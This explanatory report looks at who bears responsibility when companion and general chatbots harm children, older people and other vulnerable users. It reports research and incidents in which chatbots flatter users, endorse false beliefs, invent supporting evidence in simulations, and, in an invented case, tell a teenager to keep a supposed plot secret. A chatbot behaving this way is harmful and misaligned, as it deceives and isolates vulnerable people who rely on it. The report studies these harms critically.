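# Responsibility for the influence of chatbots on children, older people and other vulnerable users

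## Caring chatbots, vulnerable users and the parties involved

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, handles many tasks, though some people also use it for company or emotional support. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, is presented as a friend, partner or character with whom the user can have an ongoing relationship. Both kinds produce simulated empathy, which is language that expresses care or feeling from a system that nobody has shown to have either.

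Some companion chatbots have tens of millions of active users, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the research for governments. Its evidence on psychological effects is mixed. Some studies link heavy use to greater loneliness and emotional dependence, others find that chatbots relieve loneliness, and chatbots built for mental health care can bring small to moderate improvements in depression. The report found no clear evidence, as of February 2026, that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. Meanwhile, families have sued over deaths and breakdowns that followed long conversations with chatbots. The dispute is over who, if anyone, should be held responsible when a person who is easily misled or hurt comes to harm.

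### How a language model comes to sound caring

The care in a chatbot's replies starts with human writing. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer (the company that trains the model) has the model predict the next words in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Novels, advice columns and forum threads about bereavement are full of condolence, so a model that predicts them well will produce condolence when it fits the preceding text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build a theory on this in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining gives a model a repertoire of simulated characters, and that later training picks out one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in a shorter account, *The persona selection model*, that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and admits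 that it would not know how to train an assistant without it. Anthropic is less sure that the theory is complete, or that it will still hold as the later training grows longer.

For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and recorded the internal activity that went with each. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the pattern for "loving" became active before and during the model's sympathetic reply. Artificially strengthening that pattern made the replies more sycophantic, that is, more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. When a user believed that their paintings foretold disasters, the unaltered model put this down to coincidence, while the altered one praised the user's gift. Weakening the pattern made the replies less sycophantic and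 harsher. Anthropic notes that these findings do not settle whether the model feels anything.

After pretraining, the developer shapes how the assistant replies in a stage called post-training. One method is to collect examples of good replies and train the model to imitate them. Warm examples make the replies warmer, but they may also change other things. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in a set of real conversations in a warmer style, trained five models on them, and tested the models on factual and medical questions. Errors rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question. Three of the models were also trained on cold, neutral versions of the same replies and showed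 no comparable loss of accuracy, so the warmth itself is probably the cause.

Developers also train chatbots on people's approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the chatbot's model towards replies that score well. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this procedure makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's mistake. In their idealised version, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the reply's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises for reward.

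In a hypothetical example, 30% of a model's replies agree with a false claim, 70% correct it, and each agreeing reply earns one unit more reward than each correcting one. Training at β = 1 raises the share of agreeing replies to 54%, and training at β = 2 raises it to 76%. If the correcting replies earn the extra unit instead, training at β = 1 cuts the share of agreeing replies to 14%. The direction of the change therefore depends on which replies earn more reward. Shapira and his co-authors generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions that contained a user's error, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, since someone who holds a mistaken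 belief will tend to like an answer that repeats it.

But human ratings are probably not the whole explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examined three collections of such ratings. People favoured the more agreeable reply by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often largest where the user was right. But when users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating reply by 23 points.

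Many developers now have another model rate replies against written criteria, which can also reward agreement. When the Meta researchers had a model write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values, and 39.9% of its replies agreed when they should not have, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The difference was modest, even though the researchers had picked the 20 values as likely to cause trouble.

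The operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, then builds a product around the model. It writes persona instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message and which can describe a devoted partner or a brisk tutor. It may add memory, which is software that saves details from earlier conversations and inserts them ahead of the new message, so that the chatbot can ask how a mother's operation went. Memory may also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, so the result measures how sensitive the models are but is little evidence of how often this happens in real products. Voice adds cues that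 text lacks, such as a soft tone or a pause before bad news.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented example of training on approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company conceded that the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Staff could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

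The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues are most suspicious of this kind of rating because it comes from the person who wrote the message. For example, a user who is sure that coworkers are plotting against them would be rating the chatbot's reply to that claim.

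Responsibility depends as much on what OpenAI knew beforehand. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were working on emotional reliance, but no pre-launch test measured either. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. This is OpenAI's own account, and it describes no individual who came to harm.

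GPT-4o itself stayed in use much longer. OpenAI withdrew it once, restored it after some paying users asked for it back, and then announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The technology news site The Decoder quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing it as "a model that some users really love" and one that was harming others.

### The ELIZA effect

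People confided in computers decades before today's chatbots. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to see more understanding or empathy in a program than its workings justify. It is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human.

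Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression that a chatbot has a mind to seeing a face in a cloud. Until recently only people produced fluent, responsive language, so such language strongly suggests a mind behind it, and knowing that it comes from a computer may not dispel that impression. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the illusion soon wore off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance does not make it correct to attribute a mind to a model, and could simply strengthen the impression that it has one.

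They also distinguish anthropomorphism, which happens in the user, from anthropomorphic design, which is the company's use of names, faces, voices and first-person talk of feelings. If the user's reaction is a normal human one, a company that adds these cues can expect it, and has a weak case for saying that the user alone is responsible. The same cues may also comfort a person who has nobody else to talk to.

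### Lasting and passing vulnerability

Some people are less able than others to discount such cues, and for some of them this lasts for years. Children are still learning which sources to trust and what a relationship involves. Dementia erodes the memory and judgement a person needs to check a claim, and someone living with it may forget that a friendly chatbot is a program. Psychotic illness can cause fixed false beliefs, and people who have it tend to remain susceptible between episodes.

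Grief, isolation after a move or a suicidal crisis can put a capable adult in a similar position for a few weeks. Operators have a harder time identifying this temporary vulnerability. They can ask for a user's age at sign-up, but a bereavement shows only in the conversation, if at all. Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people with existing difficulties tend to use chatbots more heavily.

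Dementia, bereavement and isolation become more common in later life, and these raise the risk, rather than age itself. A healthy eighty-year-old is as entitled as anyone else to decide whom or what to confide in. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults in England and Wales are presumed able to make their own decisions, and no one may conclude otherwise merely from a person's age. A rule that treated every older user as vulnerable would patronise most of them and fail to protect isolated younger adults.

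### Who might have to answer

The developer chooses the training data, the rewards and the tests a model must pass. The operator writes the persona, sets the age limit and decides what happens when a user mentions suicide. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT. The operator of a small companion app may instead rent its model from another company. In that case, the developer may never see the conversations, and the operator knows little about the training.

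An investor or parent company may have funded the operator and pressed it to grow. An app store distributes the product and displays an age rating. Parents and carers, whether relatives or paid staff, are closer to the user, and parents may control the phone. A school or clinician may have recommended a chatbot or missed signs of trouble. Users make choices too, and an adult's choices carry more responsibility than a child's. The state decides which rules apply and how seriously to enforce them. The chatbot itself is not a candidate for responsibility, since no legal system treats it as a person who can be sued.

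People disagree about how to share blame among these parties, partly because they conflate different senses of "responsible". An invented case helps distinguish them. Jonas is fifteen, has just moved to a new town and knows nobody. He gives a false age to join a companion app, whose operator rents its model from a separate developer. For three months he spends his nights talking to a character called Wren. He comes to believe that his classmates are planning to attack him. Wren replies as if the plan were real and advises him to tell no one. One night, while running from imagined pursuers, he falls and is badly injured.

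Causal responsibility covers whatever contributed to the fall, which may include the replies, the move, the classmates who ignored him and an illness that was already beginning. Moral responsibility means blame, and depends on what each party knew and could have done. The classmates may have contributed and still deserve no blame. Legal responsibility depends on what a court or statute attaches consequences to. It can be narrower than moral blame, as when an investor pushed for longer sessions but the court cannot hold them liable. It can also be wider, because a manufacturer may have to pay for a dangerous product that it made with care.

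### What a court would need

Suppose that Jonas's parents sue the operator for negligence in an American court. They must first establish that the operator had a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. They must then prove breach, a failure to take those steps. They might show that the operator never tested how Wren responds to a user who feels persecuted, or that it ran the test, disliked the result and released the character anyway. In the GPT-4o episode, evidence of this kind included testers' unease and the lack of a test for a risk that staff had already discussed. A court would still have to decide what a reasonable company would have done at the time.

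Factual causation is often harder to prove. The parents must show that, more likely than not, Jonas would not have been hurt without the operator's conduct, or that this conduct was a substantial factor in his injury. This depends on whether replies like Wren's can strengthen a false belief in anyone, and whether they did so in Jonas, who was lonely before he opened the app and might have fallen ill anyway. The relevant comparison is with what would have happened if Wren had questioned the plot and urged him to talk to his parents, but there is no record of such a conversation because it never took place.

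Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company in the operator's place could have anticipated it. The company need not have anticipated a fall in the dark specifically, only harm of that general kind. Public knowledge of a risk makes the harm more foreseeable for the whole industry. After OpenAI linked sycophancy to mental health and emotional over-reliance in May 2025, a competitor could less easily claim that such harm was a surprise.

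The parents could also argue that the app had a design defect, meaning that its design made it unreasonably dangerous. This claim depends more on the product than on how careful the operator was, and many American courts ask whether a safer design was feasible. If Wren's persona instructions called for secrecy, the parents could offer the same character without that instruction as the safer design. The operator would probably reply that a conversation is not a product.

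The available kinds of evidence are much more relevant to some of these elements than to others, and none of them creates the duty of care, which is mainly a question of law.

| Kind of evidence | Element it can help prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical models | Foreseeability: a way in which harm could arise | Whether it happens to real people |
| Experiments with people | Factual causation, first half: such replies can have such an effect | Whether they had it on this user |
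| Simulated-user tests | Breach and design defect: how the chatbot responds, and whether another design does better | How real users react |
| Records and surveys of real use | Foreseeability: how often warning signs appear | Whether the chatbot caused them |
| The injured user's own chat log | Breach, and factual causation, second half: what the user read and when | What would have happened without it |
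| Case reports | Foreseeability: notice to companies, once published | How common the harm is, and its cause |
| Company documents | Breach and foreseeability: what staff knew before release | Whether the failure injured this user |

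## Theoretical models of changing beliefs and growing attachment

In a theoretical model, researchers specify how a user reasons and how a chatbot replies, then work out where the conversation leads. In some of these models, the user makes no error of logic and still ends up nearly certain of something false. Such models offer one way to examine an argument the operator in Jonas's case might make, that only someone already ill could come to believe in a plot because a chatbot kept agreeing with them.

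### How selected evidence misleads

Such models rest on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

A hypothetical example shows how a chatbot can mislead a user by leaving out evidence. The user initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. Of ten items of evidence, five each double the odds and five each halve them, so a user who sees all ten stays at 50%. If the chatbot passes on only the five favourable items, and the user does not know that it left any out, the odds double five times to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

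All five items are genuine and the arithmetic is correct. The user's only mistake is treating the five as a fair sample. A user who knew that there were ten items and that the chatbot passes on only favourable ones would treat the missing five as evidence against the claim and stay at 50%.

### The Bayesian model of a delusional spiral

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot make each other's statements of a false belief stronger. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model it as selection of this kind, repeated round after round. Their user is unsure about a fact H, for example whether vaccines are safe (H = 1) or dangerous (H = 0). In the simulations H = 1 is the truth, and the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

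1. **Message.** The user voices an opinion, H*, at random but in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous voices that view 60% of the time.
2. **Evidence.** The bot looks up two items, such as news reports. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. **Reply.** With probability π the bot is sycophantic. It then picks the reply ρ that maximises p(H = H* | ρ), the user's confidence in the opinion they have just voiced, and it will invent an item if neither real one serves. Otherwise it reports one of the two items at random, truthfully.
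4. **Update.** The user applies Bayes' rule: p_new(H) ∝ p′(ρ | H) × p_old(H). Here p′(ρ | H) is how likely the user thinks that reply would be for a given H, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one.

The new belief then shapes the next message, and the cycle repeats. A "naive" user assumes that π is zero, so they treat every reply as a fair sample. Each reply then multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 3/2.

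Suppose the user opens with a doubt about the flu vaccine. A sycophantic bot answers with a report of a severe reaction, and the user goes from 50% to 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous. The user is now more likely to express another doubt than a hope, and a second such reply raises their confidence to 69%. Once the replies against vaccines outnumber those in favour by twelve, the user is more than 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral because someone so confident might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

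The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of all users became certain of the falsehood. The other half became certain of the truth, but only because they had happened to voice it first. A comparison bot that invented items at random caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero, because only the sycophantic bot based its inventions on what the user had just said.

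Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar result by algebra. They assume that the chatbot generates its examples from the user's own guess, while the user takes them for independent evidence. The average belief across many users then stays the same, because the examples carry no information about the world, but each user grows steadily more certain of the guess they started with. A survey of average beliefs could therefore miss the effect.

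Chandra and colleagues estimate π, the measure of sycophancy, at roughly 50–70% for real chatbots, based on tests of leading models that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. Batista and Griffiths cite a narrower measure from the same tests, in which the models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases. This measure is closer to the harm in question, so the higher values of π may overstate how often a current chatbot would endorse a falsehood.

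### Truthful bots and warned users

As a possible remedy, Chandra and colleagues tested a bot that states only truths but still chooses which truth to report. Spirals became less common, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot, even at π = 0.1.

This follows from the model's settings. When the user expresses the false view, an impartial bot reports an item that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot can do so whenever at least one of its two items supports the view, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If the bot is sycophantic in more than about 42% of rounds, a user who keeps expressing the false view will receive more support than contradiction, even though every item reported is true. Letting a chatbot search the web and cite its sources would therefore not be enough to prevent this if it still picks the sources that please the user.

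The other remedy is to warn users that the bot may be sycophantic. This "informed" user doesn't know how often the bot flatters, and estimates π and H together as the conversation goes on. When the bot flatters constantly, the user soon notices, discounts everything it reports and stays near 50%, avoiding delusion but learning nothing about H. When the bot flatters only some of the time, its replies still contain real information, so the user reasonably gives them some weight and can be misled by an unlucky run. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and became less common at higher values. When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the truthful bot misled informed users more often than the inventing one did, probably because flattery is harder to detect in selected truths than in fabrications.

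But the warning helped a great deal. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, points out that the charts for informed users stop at 1.5%, while those for naive users run to 60%. Some error of this size is unavoidable. Probability theory shows that a person who starts at even odds and has a correct picture of their source will still reach 99% confidence in a falsehood up to about one time in 99. The same limit applies to informed users when averaged over the values of π they consider possible. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from the naive user's belief that the bot is impartial. The "ideal" reasoner of the paper's title reasons logically from this mistaken belief.

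That raises the question of who could have corrected the mistake. An operator that presents its chatbot as an honest friend encourages the naive assumption. A warning at sign-up counters that assumption, but only for users who understand and remember the warning. A young child may do neither, and someone with dementia who forgets it is back in the naive user's position.

Protecting the user may also fail to protect the people around them. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) adds a third person who talks to the user afterwards and takes them for an honest source. Informed users almost never became deluded, yet their effect on the listener was 85 to 95% as large as that of naive users. Konigsberg attributes this to mild bias, which sounds reasonable and raises no alarm. Part of the effect may also come from the measure, which is how far the listener's belief differs from what it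 would have been if the user had talked to an impartial bot. A warned user who learned nothing from a flattering bot has nothing useful to pass on, and that loss counts towards the effect too.

### A tipping point

In Chandra's model even a little sycophancy adds some risk. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, propose a model with a threshold instead. They track the logarithm of the odds in favour of the delusional view, which they also call H, and let it change continuously:

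dH/dt = aH − r₂e^H + r₁e^(−H) − r₂ + r₁

Here r₁ is the user's own tendency to drift towards the delusion and r₂ the tendency to drift back to reality. The feedback strength a is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery. If r₁ and r₂ both equal r, the user's scepticism outweighs the feedback as long as a is below 2r, and belief returns to 50%. Above 2r, the 50% position becomes unstable. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, for example, belief settles at about 90% in one direction or the other.

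A user with r₁ greater than r₂ already leans towards the delusion, and strong feedback makes them lean further. Reliable outside evidence can pull them back if it is strong enough to overcome the feedback. The same chatbot behaviour could therefore do no lasting harm to one person but push another past the tipping point. However, Ghosh and colleagues did not estimate any of these quantities from real users, and nobody knows whether an actual person has a tipping point or where it would be.

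### A two-way model fitted to real conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The logs came mostly through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

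The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones. They allowed for four pathways, from each party to the other and from each party to its own later messages. For a user's message, the model is:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

The term z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is that of the user's own. Each z jumps when a delusional message arrives and then fades at a constant rate. Each β converts that influence into log-odds. An equation of the same form describes the chatbot's messages.

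| Pathway | Strength at first (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

Users set off the sharp rises in delusional content. A delusional message from the user had a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest average effect was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. A language model generates each reply from text that includes its own earlier replies.

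Chandra's bot does not do this, because it chooses each reply afresh. If Mehta and colleagues are right, making a chatbot less sycophantic would leave much of the problem unsolved, and developers should also test whether it can recover after a bad reply. In Jonas's case, the parents could ask whether Wren, after first agreeing that the plot was real, ever retracted that.

Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version in which the chatbot echoes the user but does not influence them. It matched the data much less well. This counts against the view that the users would have written the same things whatever the chatbot replied, but does not refute it. The method detects whether one party's messages help to predict the other's, and something outside the conversation could produce the same pattern. For instance, a developing manic episode might make a user's messages more delusional by the day, and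 the chatbot's replies would then come before each increase without causing it. The way the 19 people were selected also made them unusual, and at least two of three human raters disagreed with the software on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional.

### Clinical accounts of vulnerability

Psychiatrists start with people whose thinking or circumstances already put them at risk, and ask how a chatbot might add to that risk. The term AI-associated psychosis describes psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis and does not specify what causes the symptoms.

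Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe the same loop in clinical terms. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user restates it more firmly, which shapes the next reply. They expect the loop to be more dangerous for people with psychosis, who tend to reach confident conclusions on little evidence. If each reply in Chandra's model multiplied such a user's odds by 3 instead of 3/2, a surplus of five supporting replies would take them past 99%, compared with twelve for the careful reasoner.

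As a demonstration, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, and another copy play the chatbot. Across 300 conversations, paranoia in either one's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message. But the researchers had told many of the simulated workers to be paranoid and had given the chatbot preset personas, some of which reinforced paranoia, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react.

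In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) hypothesize that the spiral combines agreement with two other chatbot behaviors: copying the user's wording and style, and making up new material from the user's own life. Wren, for example, might agree with Jonas that there is a plot, adopt his private nickname for the plotters, and explain how a particular classmate's remark fits in.

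They also use a classification by Flathers and colleagues, in which a chatbot can be an amplifier that worsens an existing psychotic illness or a catalyst that sets off new delusions in someone previously healthy. The catalyst role may be better compared to how people come to believe conspiracy theories or join cults. Augustin and colleagues are wary of the phrase *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, because the chatbot has no beliefs to share.

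Several of the proposed risk factors reinforce one another. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe a typical path in which users start with ordinary tasks, move on to personal or philosophical topics, trust the chatbot and disclose more to it, and eventually fixate on one theme. Loneliness and stress make long sessions more likely, and lost sleep makes clear thinking harder. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* relates this to diathesis–stress theory, in which illness results from a predisposition combined with strain. On this view, a chatbot's constant availability can add to the strain by disturbing sleep and encouraging withdrawal, especially in adolescents, whose brains are still developing.

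Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that the illness comes first. A person in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, avoid friends and talk to a chatbot all night. The heavy use is then a symptom, though it could still make the illness worse. If Jonas already suspected his classmates when he first opened the app, his parents could show at most that Wren strengthened the suspicion.

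### Social compensation and attachment

The models so far do not explain why anyone would keep talking to a chatbot for months. According to the social compensation hypothesis, people with too little human contact look for a substitute, and a chatbot is cheap and always available, and never rejects them. The substitute may work, as *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, 2024) found that people who lacked company felt less lonely as a result of using companion apps.

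Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, tested the hypothesis on 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. Users with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using it, and more willing to confide in the chatbot. Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Network size had no clear link to how intensively people used the platform or how much of their chat history was about companionship. Single people were less likely to use the platform for companionship than those with partners, though being single is a poor measure of isolation.

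The hypothesis also suggests that isolated users should benefit most from a substitute. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this. People with small social networks reported lower well-being whether or not they used chatbots for company. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they cannot tell whether chatbots fail as a substitute or merely attract people who are already unhappy.

Compensation could turn into emotional dependence, where a user relies on a chatbot so much that its absence distresses them or it displaces other support. A chatbot that relieves loneliness may also remove the discomfort that would have pushed the user to call a friend. Dohnány and colleagues expect this particularly in socially anxious people, who risk rejection when they talk to people but not when they talk to a chatbot. An isolated older person may have few friends left to call, so a chatbot might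 displace very little and do more good.

Attachment also affects belief. In Chandra's model, the user learns about the world only from the bot, which is unrealistic for most people but less so for someone who has withdrawn from everyone else. In Ghosh's model, outside evidence can end a spiral, and friends and relatives supply such evidence. When Wren advised Jonas to tell no one, it was cutting off that evidence.

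### From a possible mechanism to an actual injury

In the Bayesian models, even a healthy, careful user can be misled by steady agreement if they trust the chatbot and hear little from anyone else. This answers part of the operator's argument. The published models also add to the public knowledge that makes such harm foreseeable.

We cannot estimate from the models how often this happens. Chandra and colleagues chose their settings for plausibility and convenience, and the 50% of users who end up deluded at π = 1 are simulated users who only exchange a hundred messages about one question. The paper cites OpenAI's Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people, but the 0.1% would have to come from observing real users.

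Chandra and colleagues also claim too much when they describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a chatbot's influence. A person who stubbornly ignores chatbots, or who asks a sister before acting on anything, would do better than the naive user in the model despite being worse at probability.

A model also cannot establish that a chatbot caused a particular injury. In a simulation, the researcher can replay the conversation with an impartial bot, which nobody can do for Jonas. His parents would need evidence about him, such as whether he grew more certain after Wren's replies. According to Augustin and colleagues, no case reported by June 2026 had established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

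## Experiments on attachment and emotional dependence

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to chatbots at random, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot and not from the sort of person who would choose it. If Jonas's parents had to show that a caring style can make a teenager feel close to a chatbot, experiments would be their best general evidence.

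### A warm style and a plain one

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, for *I am here for you*. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The "relational" chatbot writes in the first person, says it cares about the student and promises always to be there. The "transparent" chatbot gives similar advice in an impersonal tone and mentions that AI has no feelings. The children then rated both from 1 to 5.

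| Children's rating | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 (difference not significant) |

Style mattered most for closeness, where it accounted for about a quarter of the relevant variation in ratings, compared with about 2% for trust. The results only weakly support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the children found both styles similarly helpful. The raw gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), though only the trust gap was statistically significant.

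The children read transcripts instead of chatting, so their ratings reflect first impressions of someone else's conversation. The two chatbots also differed in more than honesty, since the transparent one offered little praise and talked about students in general. A chatbot could be warm and still remind a child that it is a program. That design might be easier to defend in a lawsuit, but the experiment did not test how children would respond to it.

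Among those who expressed a view, 66.8% of the children and 53.4% of the parents preferred the relational chatbot. A safeguard that relies on parents to choose the plainer setting would therefore miss many families.

The children who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one, by about half a standard deviation. (Roughly two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) They were also more anxious, which fits the idea that people turn to chatbots to make up for a lack of company. But their average anxiety score was 51.3, close to the norm of 50, while the children who preferred the transparent style were further from the norm, with an average of 44.9.

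### A month with ChatGPT, three weeks with Replika

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use, and detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these.

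People who chose to talk for much longer than others tended to be lonelier, see less of other people and depend more on the chatbot. This part of the study was not randomised, so the finding is as consistent with lonely people talking more as with talking making people lonely. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the associations were also very small, no larger than 0.06 on a standardised scale. They add that everybody in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether people would have been better off without it.

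*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same trial, did find a difference between the groups in whether participants preferred to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned personal topics, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% over the month and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned open-ended conversations, the preference for humans fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Both preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

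Topics were assigned at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift. Its meaning is less clear. Shi and colleagues fear that each good experience with a chatbot makes the next one more likely and leaves less room for friends. But participants may just have learned that ChatGPT handled such conversations better than they expected, and a stated preference doesn't show that they stopped calling people.

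Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (satisfaction with friendships and sense of belonging) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

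Replika also did not prove especially hard to give up. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had continued using it at all, compared with 62% of the word-game players. The researchers paid these participants to try an app they had not sought out, so the result may not apply to people who download a companion because they want one.

People who wanted company at the start of the study tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had a larger effect, usually a good one, on their interactions with friends and family. Their social health scores did not show a corresponding change. Either the benefit was too subtle for the scale to detect, or people who liked the chatbot credited it with more than it did.

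### Chatbots that seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's warmth directly. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that was associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They added this pattern at different strengths to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal (−1) to intensely friendly (+1). They then assigned each of 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to one version for a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

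The table compares people who had the relationship-seeking versions with those who had the relationship-avoiding ones. Points are out of 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
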